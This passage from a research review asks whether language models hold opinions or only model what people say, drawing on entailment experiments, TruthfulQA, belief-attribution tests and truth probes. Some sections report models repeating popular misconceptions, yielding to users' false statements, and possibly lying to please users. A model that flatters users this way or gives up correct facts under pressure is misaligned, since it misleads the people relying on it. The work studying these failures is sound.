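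They measured how often an entailed pair scored higher than a pair without entailment, where 50% is no better than guessing. The theory predicts a figure below 50%, because entailed pairs should score near zero and most others should score higher. The figure was above 50% on all four large collections. The score detected entailment better than a baseline that used only sentence length, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Relative to how likely each sentence was on its own, the models gave higher probabilities to sentences that the preceding text entailed.

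Models that were better at predicting ordinary web text also separated the pairs better on these collections. The researchers found the same trend within a single model, Pythia-12b, by testing copies saved at different points in its training. Later copies separated the pairs better, with a sharp improvement on three of the collections after about a billion tokens. The argument from prediction would lead us to expect these results.

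The reversal remained when the researchers removed contradictions, although some of the correlations were weaker. People avoid contradicting themselves, so contradictions could have lowered the scores of pairs without entailment. The researchers also used labelled pairs to learn the best weight for each of the four probabilities, and these weights mostly had the reversed signs. The two terms involving y alone mattered less, perhaps because models tend to copy earlier text and so overestimate how often people repeat a sentence.

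A simpler explanation is that an entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence before it, and models assign higher probability to words that have already appeared. One of the smaller sets partly controls for this. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", and both of the shorter sentences repeat one name. The reversed score worked better than the original on this set. But "Mia" is also the more recent name, so a model that assigned higher probability to recent words might produce the same result.

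The original sign held for sentences with "and" or "or", and mostly held for sentences with numbers. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but hardly anyone would say those two sentences in a row.

### Why people state what already follows

The reversed sign suggested that people often state things their readers could already infer, so the researchers looked for examples in six collections of text. They used two automatic classifiers to find runs of six sentences in which the sixth followed from the other five. They kept only the runs that both classifiers identified, then removed mistakes by hand.

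| Source of text | Sentences that followed from the previous five |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

These shares are small but much larger than the theory allows. Under the researchers' cautious assumption about how much information an ordinary sentence carries, at most about one in 20,000 of a Gricean speaker's sentences would be entailed. Even on Wikipedia, the rate was about one in 400.

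About 44% of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier point. One Yelp reviewer complained about finding a lemon in a beer and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." About 36% were summaries or conclusions. Another reviewer described a restaurant's oysters as watery and too salty, then ended by expressing disappointment in them. Some common expressions work similarly. Someone who has just described a quiet man and his loud wife adds little by concluding that opposites attract.

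One explanation Merrill and colleagues considered for the reversed sign is that people might repeat themselves in case their listener missed something. To test this, they changed the score so that the opening sentence appeared five times in each term, which leaves the speaker little reason to worry that the listener missed it. If that worry caused the reversal, the original sign should have returned, but the reversed score improved instead. Adding blank spaces instead of repetitions also improved it, so the models probably benefited from the extra computation that longer inputs allow.

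The researchers found more promise in the idea that people give reasons before they state a conclusion. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to process, which lowers the cost of stating it. If Δ(x, y) is the amount by which saying x first lowers the cost of y, the measured score becomes

E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

Here E(x, y) is the value the original theory predicts. If explanations lower the cost enough, entailed conclusions can score higher than unrelated remarks.

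The researchers found weak support for this. "Olivia lives in Paris" leads easily to "Olivia lives in France", but less easily if "James lives in Tokyo" comes between them. In all the models with around 70 billion parameters, the score fell as the researchers added such distractions. Smaller models gave inconsistent results. The account also doesn't specify what makes one sentence a good explanation of another, or yet predict which constructions keep the original sign. The reversal may also come from the models systematically misjudging the probabilities rather than from how people write.

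The reversal limits what the experiment proves, because a researcher applying the 2022 theory without labelled examples would have read the score backwards. The probabilities clearly vary with entailment, as the argument from prediction requires, but nobody has yet derived this pattern from a theory of how people speak.

### How much a model needs to learn from

Other experiments separate the use of a phrase from its meaning more directly. In "He can't boil an egg, let alone roast a goose", the words "let alone" imply that roasting a goose is harder than boiling an egg. To understand the phrase, a reader has to know both its grammar and which of the two things ranks higher on some scale. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) tested BabyLM models, which train on roughly as much language as a person encounters while growing up. The models learned the phrase's grammatical properties, even when the training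 text had no direct examples of it or related constructions, but they showed no grasp of its meaning. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) found that models of about 400 million parameters can learn the meaning of such constructions, while smaller models and those trained on human-scale data still do worse.

The usage view therefore describes the BabyLM models' grasp of "let alone" well, but it doesn't hold for every model trained on text. Cheng and Cotterell also cite studies in which models with only pretraining did worse than people at working out what a speaker implies or presupposes. A model can predict text fairly well before it learns everything that would help it predict.

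*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) measured how much the presence of a thing in a child's surroundings helped a model predict the word for it. The study used recordings of speech to children, with one token for the thing and a different token for the spoken word. Early in training, the benefit depended on how often the two tokens had appeared in the same stretch of text. Later improvements no longer followed these counts, which suggests that the models had begun to use richer patterns. The study concerns words for things rather than opinions, but it counts against the idea that models only ever learn which words tend to appear together.

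### Knowing what an opinion implies

Datasets such as RTE and MNLI record what people generally take to follow from a sentence, which isn't always what strictly follows. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this "entailment by democracy" and warns that a model could score well by copying common errors in reasoning. This is a serious fault in a test of logic, but it matters less for studying common opinions, because a model that represents an opinion accurately should also represent the conclusions its holders draw from it, even those that don't follow.

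The theory suits some expressions better than others. A Gricean speaker could easily say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but would hardly ever say "Bless you", which people say all the time even though it conveys very little information. The theory also assumes that every speaker has a complete and consistent set of beliefs, so it cannot describe someone who half believes a claim or who has never considered whether "opposites attract" is a general law. And since writers tend to leave out the obvious, some of the most widely held opinions may rarely be stated directly in text.

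Even for plain assertions, the theorem and the experiments concern relations between sentences. "The Earth is flat" entails "The Earth is not a sphere", but the formula for E has no term for whether either is true. The average that a model learns also includes speakers with every belief state, and the proof requires each state to have some chance of appearing. The theorem doesn't identify any of these states as the model's own. A perfect model of that average could work out what an opinion implies without holding it, as Sperber's Mary does for Peter.

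Cheng and Cotterell also point out that finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. The entailment score comes from the model's own predictions, so it does show that entailment, or something that usually accompanies it, affects those predictions, but it doesn't show that the model endorses what the sentences claim.

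## The view that models learn people's opinions without holding them

On this view, a model learns which people hold which opinions without holding those opinions itself. It will warn that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis when it continues a worried grandmother's letter, but deny this when it continues a rheumatologist's lecture.

### Models of the people who write

Brette's complaint that a corpus contradicts itself applies much less to single documents. Most have a single author with one set of opinions, so a model can predict the rest of a document better if it infers from the opening what the author thinks. Andreas (2022) bases his account in *Language Models as Agent Models* on this inference. His example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, so to continue the text plausibly, a model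 has to predict what else someone who does would believe.

Andreas describes writing as three steps:

(B, D) ~ p(B, D)

I ~ p(I | B, D)

U ~ p(U | I)

The symbol ~ means that the quantity on the left is drawn at random from the distribution on the right. The writer's beliefs B and desires D lead her to form an intention I, such as to warn her son or to be polite, and she then produces an utterance U to carry it out. A language model receives only U. The speakers in Merrill and colleagues' theory always try to inform their listeners, but Andreas's writers can want other things, so his scheme can account for polite formulas. A bishop and an atheist have different beliefs, but both can want to be courteous, form the same intention and say "bless you".

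Andreas claims that models trained on such text sometimes infer rough, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, wants and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write next.

Andreas illustrates both claims with an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, without labeling the author's type. He trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles, split equally among the three types. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting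 state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

The network did not learn a single view of the invented world. Andreas concludes that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold a belief about any particular claim, and that only the individual writers it represents have beliefs. The experiment shows that next-word prediction can produce this result, although real authors do more than list statements at random.

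Andreas also reviews evidence from ordinary text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. They found a single unit that indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. They could make the network write praise or complaints by fixing this unit at its highest or lowest value. Reviewers disagree about the same products, so the network had learned something about opinions without adopting one. However, liking a product is much simpler than having a view on the causes of arthritis.

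Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was described as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat was described as never having seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. The model attributed a common mistake to Pat without repeating it in the narrator's voice. But it also contradicted itself in another text, writing that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died and that their mother always made it for them in childhood. Andreas takes such errors to show that the models of 2022 only sometimes kept track of a consistent writer.

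### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. A developer can turn a trained model into a simple chatbot by placing hidden text before the conversation. This text describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue, like the opening of a play script. The model continues the script with the sort of thing this assistant would say. If a user asks for the capital of France, it answers "Paris" because a knowledgeable assistant would.

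Shanahan and colleagues also describe the chatbot's mistakes as role play. Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and now names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. A person who said this would be sincerely mistaken, but they say the model is playing someone who is well informed as of 2018. Similarly, a model that warns a user against cracking their knuckles could be playing a helpful person who holds a common opinion.

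A model need not settle on a part in advance, as an actor usually does. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. A human player would pick an object and keep to it, but the chatbot only has to make each answer consistent with the earlier ones. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have picked one at the start. It could pick one if it had a hidden monologue in which to write it down.

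They argue that characters work like the object in the game. The conversation so far fits many characters, and each new line rules some out. They conclude that a model has no "true authentic voice" behind its characters and no beliefs of its own. However, they are discussing base models, which have only been pretrained, and most people use models that developers have fine-tuned to play one particular character.

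### What would hold the opinion

*You've never talked to a language model* (2023) compares the network to an author who writes the characters in a conversation. The network predicts both sides, and only the software around it stops it from writing the user's lines as well. Similarly, a chess engine could switch sides mid-game and play just as well, whereas a human would play worse for a while. When a user insists that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and the assistant denies it, the network assigns probabilities to both speakers' words, so neither opinion is obviously its own.

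The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". He identifies them with virtual entities tied to a conversation and its memory, rather than with the abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains that different machines may process successive replies, each receiving the earlier conversation. Chalmers calls this sequence a thread and suggests that a persona that stays consistent enough along it can be a single lasting conversation partner. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects this suggestion, which he connects with Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, where overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits matter most.

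Whether an opinion belongs to the conversation, the assistant character or the network affects how long it lasts and where to look for it. Suppose a user talks a chatbot into agreeing that opposites attract. If that opinion belongs to the conversation, it ends when the conversation does, and the same network may be expressing the opposite opinion in another conversation at the same time. If it belongs to the assistant character, it should reappear whenever the assistant does. If it belongs to the network, it should affect every character the network writes. Andreas's encyclopedia gives a reason to doubt that the network has opinions of its own.

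*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects to the prefix "quasi". ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet it seems to differ from a modern model in kind, not just in degree. The essay therefore argues that philosophers will eventually have to say whether a model has quasi-beliefs or real ones. The functional definition of belief avoids some of this difficulty, because ELIZA plainly doesn't meet it.

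### Common misconceptions and TruthfulQA

Popular false claims make a good test, because a model that repeats them may be repeating what people say. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They wanted to elicit imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model gives because people often say them. They tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used this experience to write another 380 without testing them first. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis.

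Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted as true. They separately recorded whether an answer was informative. A person with two minutes per question and internet access gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time. The best model gave true answers 58% of the time.

Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-3's share of true answers fell from 37% in the version with 350 million parameters to 20% in the largest. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror" and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at predicting human text, including its mistakes.

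To check this, they changed a few words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, for example by asking about the origin of chocolate chip cookies instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better on these. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores, so odd phrasing probably wasn't the cause either.

The decline is less striking if vague answers don't count. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 14% of the time, and the largest did so 18% of the time. Larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where vagueness was no help, although no model did much better than guessing.

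Lin and colleagues also varied the text before each question. The default text was a list of trivia questions with correct answers. A "helpful" prompt introduced a Professor Smith, who researches every answer, avoids common myths, and replies "I have no comment" unless completely certain. A "harmful" prompt gave sample answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3.

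| Text before the question | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist's answers | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| Trivia questions (default) | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| Nothing | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Start of a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| Chat between two users | 47.5% | 23.3% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 21.4% |

After the conspiracy theorist's answers, GPT-3 wrote that aspartame causes cancer, diabetes, autism and several other conditions. As Professor Smith, it wrote that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems.

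Andreas uses the professor prompt's higher score as evidence that models can represent a writer who wants to tell the truth. The right-hand column weakens this argument. The professor prompt raised the share of true answers by nearly 38 percentage points, but the share of true and informative answers by only about three, less than a prompt written as the start of a blog post did. Most of the improvement came from uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment", which was recommended in the prompt. The conspiracy theorist prompt is better evidence because it cut true and informative answers by about two-fifths. But a model that had learned only usage might do the same, since usage includes what different kinds of people tend to say.

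These results describe models from 2021 and earlier. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer systems, which did better with the help of human feedback, more carefully filtered training text or a web browser. In several of these model families, scores also began to rise with size among the largest models. The benchmark has been public since 2021, so its questions and answers may be in a current model's training data. A high score today could mean that a model has learned the approved answers, and wouldn't show that it had stopped repeating other misconceptions.

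### When the user holds a false belief

If a model keeps track of who believes what, it should be able to report a belief even when it has learned that the belief is false. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about 500 true statements and 500 slightly altered, false ones. In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same statement. The right answer is always yes. When the statement was that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered that it couldn't tell what the user believed. On average, the fifteen models tested were right 92.1% of the time for true statements and 54.4% of the time for false ones. When a false belief belonged to someone else, such as Mary, they were right 80.7% of the time.

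The version published in Nature Machine Intelligence in November 2025 covers 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a user's true one. For other people's beliefs the drop was 1.6%, compared with 15.5% in older models. Newer models can therefore attribute a false belief to another person almost as well as a true one, so their trouble with the user's beliefs needs another explanation.

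Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, asked ten models the same kind of question using 18 different expressions. With "I believe", the models did 28 percentage points better on true statements than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, and the models did 14 points worse on true statements. The reversal makes sense if the models were judging whether the user was right, because doubting a true statement is a mistake, like believing a false one.

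Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion, meaning that the model checks whether the statement is true when the user has asked about the belief. When a user supposed that the First Crusade aimed to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, one model explained that the rulers were Muslim and answered that the user did not suppose it. In a sample of 9,000 written explanations, 42.9% checked the facts. When the statement was false, answers were correct 25.1% of the time if the explanation checked the facts and 75.8% of the time if it did not.

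The researchers then added a reminder that the job was not fact-checking. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. Without the reminder, models differed widely. With "I believe", Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs and one Qwen 3.5 model only 33%. The reminder raised the Qwen model's rate to 96%. Most of the failures therefore don't come from an inability to represent what the user thinks. Nguyen and Salim tested only models whose developers publish the weights, and only single questions, so the leading commercial models may behave differently in long conversations.

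This complicates the idea that a model expresses whatever opinion the context supplies. Many models answered from what they had learned about the facts, even though the user had stated the belief in the previous sentence. The assistant's usual answer interfered with the simpler task of reporting the user's belief.

A user's statement can also change a model's answers about facts. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, picked out facts that a model already got right, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then told it something false, such as that the capital is London, in one of 19 ways, and asked whether the capital was London and whether it was Paris. They counted the model as following the user only if both answers fitted the false statement.

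Across 18 models and about 66,000 statements, commands such as "Don't forget that the capital of France is London", emotional appeals and appeals to an authority swayed models more than most other wordings. Tentative statements, such as saying the capital "might be" London, swayed them less. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the user less often than smaller ones, but Qwen models did so often at every size. Most fine-tuned models were harder to sway than their base versions, with exceptions such as one Qwen model that became easier to sway.

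The base models' behaviour broadly fits Andreas's account. If a document opens with the statement that London is the capital of France, its writer probably believes it, and the later sentences will probably be consistent with it. "Don't forget that" also presupposes what follows, which may explain part of its effect. But when a model answers that London is the capital, it may have adopted the claim for the rest of the conversation, or it may only be going along with the user's terms, as a reader goes along with a novel set in an invented country. Two yes-or-no questions can't distinguish these possibilities. Du and colleagues also built their statements from templates, and statements in people's own words may have different effects.

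### Whether a consistent character has opinions

Most users talk to only one character, the assistant, and developers work to keep it stable. Suppose the assistant says that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, whoever asks and however they phrase the question, and its health advice is consistent with this. By the functional definition, the assistant believes the claim. If a critic replies that the network is only playing someone who believes it, it is hard to see what that adds.

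Supporters of the middle view concede part of this objection. Shanahan and colleagues write that once a chatbot can send emails and use other tools, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does so starts to look "a little moot". Andreas says that models that simulate goal-directed behaviour have beliefs in those contexts, in the same sense as a robot's planning software does. His encyclopedia experiment also suggests how a default set of opinions could arise. Setting the network's starting state was enough to make it write mostly as an A-type author, and fine-tuning might do something similar for the assistant, although the experiment didn't test this.

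The usual reply is that the opinion belongs to the role and ends when the role does. An actor who plays a flat-Earther every night for a year will consistently deny on stage that the Earth is round, but he will still book a flight around the world, because he believes it is round. Likewise, a model that plays the assistant can play a conspiracy theorist after a few lines of sample dialogue.

This reply is stronger for base models than for assistants. We know the actor doesn't hold the flat-Earther's opinion because he relies on a different one off stage. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a model has anything like an offstage life, so on their account there is no truer opinion behind the assistant's. A model's ability to play other characters also doesn't show that it lacks opinions, since a novelist with firm opinions can write convincing speeches for people who reject them.

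The reply does show that consistent answers aren't enough to show belief. The actor's flight is evidence of what he believes because nobody asked him about the shape of the Earth when he booked it. An assistant's denial of the knuckle claim could likewise be a line it had learned for one kind of question, so formal criteria for belief require more than direct answers.

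## What would show that a model holds an opinion

Philosophers have two main ways of telling whether a system relies on a claim or has only learned to say it. Interpretationists ask which beliefs best explain the system's behaviour as a whole. Representationalists look inside the system for a state that represents the claim and helps to produce its behaviour.

### Explaining what a system does

For interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) explains that beliefs and desires must therefore be attributed together. A mother who believes that cracking knuckles harms the hands, and wants her son's hands to be healthy, will tell him to stop. A rival pianist who believes the same thing but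 wants the boy to fail might encourage him. A chatbot that repeats the claim to a worried user could be treating it as true and trying to inform her, or treating it as false and trying to agree with her. One answer fits both explanations, so an interpretationist needs answers from many different tasks.

Most language models act only by writing, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this doesn't rule out their having beliefs. They argue that much human action now takes place in text, and that someone who did nothing but send messages could still have beliefs. They also cite experiments with bargaining games in which one version of ChatGPT offered its partner more after playing the partner's role.

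Goldstein and Levinstein take instability more seriously. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, and if a chatbot denies the knuckle claim in one conversation and repeats it in the next, neither believing the claim nor disbelieving it predicts both replies. They suggest two possible explanations. The first treats every conversation as a separate agent, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. Any opinion about knuckles would then end with its conversation. The second supposes that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the answers, and that some of them are lies. This explanation needs independent support, such as advice the model gives when nothing indicates what the user wants to hear, because otherwise any contradiction could count as a lie. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the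 evidence doesn't yet settle whether models have beliefs.

### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't work on it. An economist can test whether someone expects rain by offering her a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it doesn't. A model can't collect the dollar and may have no desire for it. But researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them, and start each conversation from the same state.

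Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four requirements, each of which a tag can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the tag to match the facts on questions where the model had every chance to learn them, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. A linguist working out an unknown language similarly assumes that its speakers are right about whether it is raining, though not necessarily about monetary policy. Popular misconceptions are therefore no use for finding the tag. Herrmann and Levinstein propose to find it with settled facts first and only then use it to look for false beliefs.

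*Coherence* requires the tag to be consistent with logic and meaning. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should get opposite tags. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same one. The tag should also work on combined statements, such as two facts joined by "and".

*Uniformity* requires the same tag to work across subjects, so that researchers who find it with sentences about cities can use it on sentences about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently in every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but they would be very hard to read.

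*Use* requires the model to rely on the tag. For example, a model might recommend an umbrella to a user who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then alter the model's activations so that the tag marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the tag. Real cases are harder to interpret, because nobody knows a model's overall method, and true beliefs are as useful for lying as for speaking honestly.

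Accuracy and coherence aren't enough even together, because properties other than truth can satisfy both. Herrmann and Levinstein give being "believed by most Westerners" as one example. On settled facts, what is true and what most people believe are nearly the same, so a tag that passed both tests might record what most people believe rather than what the model endorses. To tell which, researchers would need to use popular but false claims and check whether the model's advice treats them as true.

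### Probes and negated sentences

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's internal activations. It receives the activations but not the sentence that produced them. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results with probes for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method for Meta's LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

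The training sentences were simple labelled statements on seven subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). The researchers trained probes on six subjects and tested them on the seventh. They then negated some of the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Finally, they made the test easier by training the probes on all seven subjects and on negated sentences from a subject other than the one being tested. The ranges below cover the three network layers they tried.

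| What the probes had to judge | Science facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated sentences | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated sentences, with extra training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. A probe that ignored the negation would score around 18% on the science facts, because it would get the negation wrong wherever it had got the original sentence right. The probes did better than that, but they still often classified a sentence and its negation the same way. They had probably learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, perhaps how well the words fit together, as the usage view would lead us to expect.

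A probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the information, since another probe might find it. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a method that needs no labels and relies mainly on coherence, but Herrmann and Levinstein report that it also failed on negated sentences. In later work that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in activation space that represents truth. For statements about cities, the direction differed between positive and negated sentences. One explanation Marks and Tegmark consider is that models represent truth separately for different types of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity, and add that better methods might still find a pattern that covers all the types.

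Probes have also found signs that models attribute beliefs to others. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which simple classifiers could identify, from a model's activations, the beliefs it attributed to different characters in a story. A complete account of the knuckle claim would need one probe for what a character believes and another for what the model treats as true.

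### Whether coherence norms apply to models

It seems fair to require a believer's beliefs to be coherent, but models learn from text that contradicts itself. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) therefore ask, in *Are Language Models Rational?*, whether this requirement applies to models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but a toaster is arational, because standards of rationality don't apply to it.

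For Hofweber and colleagues, whether a state is a belief depends on what it is supposed to do. It is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. They argue that after pretraining alone, a model's internal states are only supposed to help predict text, so a false state that predicts well isn't faulty. Even a detailed and accurate internal picture of the world would only be a means to prediction, so they conclude that such a model has no beliefs and needn't be coherent. Fine-tuning that rewards true answers gives its states another purpose, which makes contradictions faults. Connecting a model to a camera, or pretraining it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect.

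For models that do have beliefs, they define credence, or strength of belief, from the answers to a yes-or-no question:

cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)]

Here as(p) is the total probability the model gives to ways of agreeing when asked "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for ways of disagreeing. Suppose that, when asked about the knuckle claim, a model gives 0.12 to agreeing, 0.48 to disagreeing, and 0.40 to other replies, such as a suggestion to see a doctor. Its credence in the claim is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48), or 0.2. If the model is coherent, its credence in the denial should be 0.8.

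The argument for coherence uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the facts, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. A model with a credence of 0.6 in the knuckle claim and 0.6 in its denial scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever is true. Moving both credences to 0.5 would lower the score to 0.50 in either case. The philosopher James Joyce proved that incoherent credences can always be improved in this way. This gives a system a reason to be coherent if it aims at the truth, but not if it aims only to reproduce text.

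If a fine-tuned chatbot contradicts itself, it is hard in practice to tell whether it has failed to be coherent or has correctly reproduced contradictory training text. Hofweber and colleagues also accept that their formula captures only what a model reveals when asked, so it wouldn't work on a model that lies.

Hofweber and colleagues give a good reason not to call a pretrained model irrational when it contradicts itself, but a weaker reason to think it can't have opinions. Under the functional definition, whether a state is a belief depends on what it does rather than what it is for, so a pretrained model could have beliefs even though its training rewarded only prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar point about people. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people keep track of the truth in many matters because it helps.

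### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turns the interpretationist standard into a statistical test. If a model has a belief about an uncertain event, the strength of that belief, expressed as a single number, should predict how the model responds to many different requests about the event.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model received a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the uncertain event was that the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it received the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly on the werewolf team, and the event was that a particular player was on that team. In the third, it received descriptions of two versions of a social science experiment, and the event was that the first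 version had produced the higher average result.

Each case came with sixteen separate prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale, or as a choice between five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other twelve posed the decision in three ways that should be equivalent:

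- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a real case costs 9 times as much as an unnecessary screening.

In all three, anyone who wants the best average result should switch from no to yes when the probability reaches 10%. Smolin and Wilder also used versions with switching points of 5%, 20% and 33.3%.

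They call the strength of belief z, a number between 0 and 1, and assume that it affects each decision through a simple formula:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a number z is log[z / (1 − z)], which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. Smolin and Wilder estimate α and β for each prompt, and require β to be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If, for illustration, β were 3 and α were 6.6, the switching point would be about 10%. The model would choose screening about 92% of the time when z is 0.2 and about 10% of the time when z is 0.05.

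The researchers fitted these values on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they estimated z from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. Then they did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

Of the nine models tested, the highly capable ones scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one hardly improved the predictions. Smolin and Wilder also fitted the formula on two domains and tested it on the third, and fitted it on two ways of posing the decision and tested it on the other. In these tests, the predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but were considerably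 worse for weaker ones.

Weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently, often needing a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. The strongest models showed little of this. Asking directly for a probability also worked well. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is evidence against distrusting everything models report, at least on subjects where they have no reason to flatter the user.

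Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single run of it. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning preceded them. Different runs had related but distinct beliefs, which gives some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's idea of separate agents.

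These results concern judgements that a model forms from a profile or transcript it is given, so they provide little evidence about common opinions absorbed from pretraining. Nearly all the prompts also named the event and asked the model to reason before answering. A model could therefore give consistent answers by repeating the same reasoning sixteen times, without holding a belief that carried over to tasks on other subjects. Smolin and Wilder claim only that attributing beliefs to the models predicts their behaviour well, and accept that a sceptic could agree and still deny that the models believe anything.

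Researchers could adapt the method to common opinions by treating each popular claim as a case and adding prompts about what people think. One number per claim should then no longer be enough, because a model that represents the knuckle claim as a popular mistake would need one number for how true it is and another for how widely people believe it.

### Giving way under pressure

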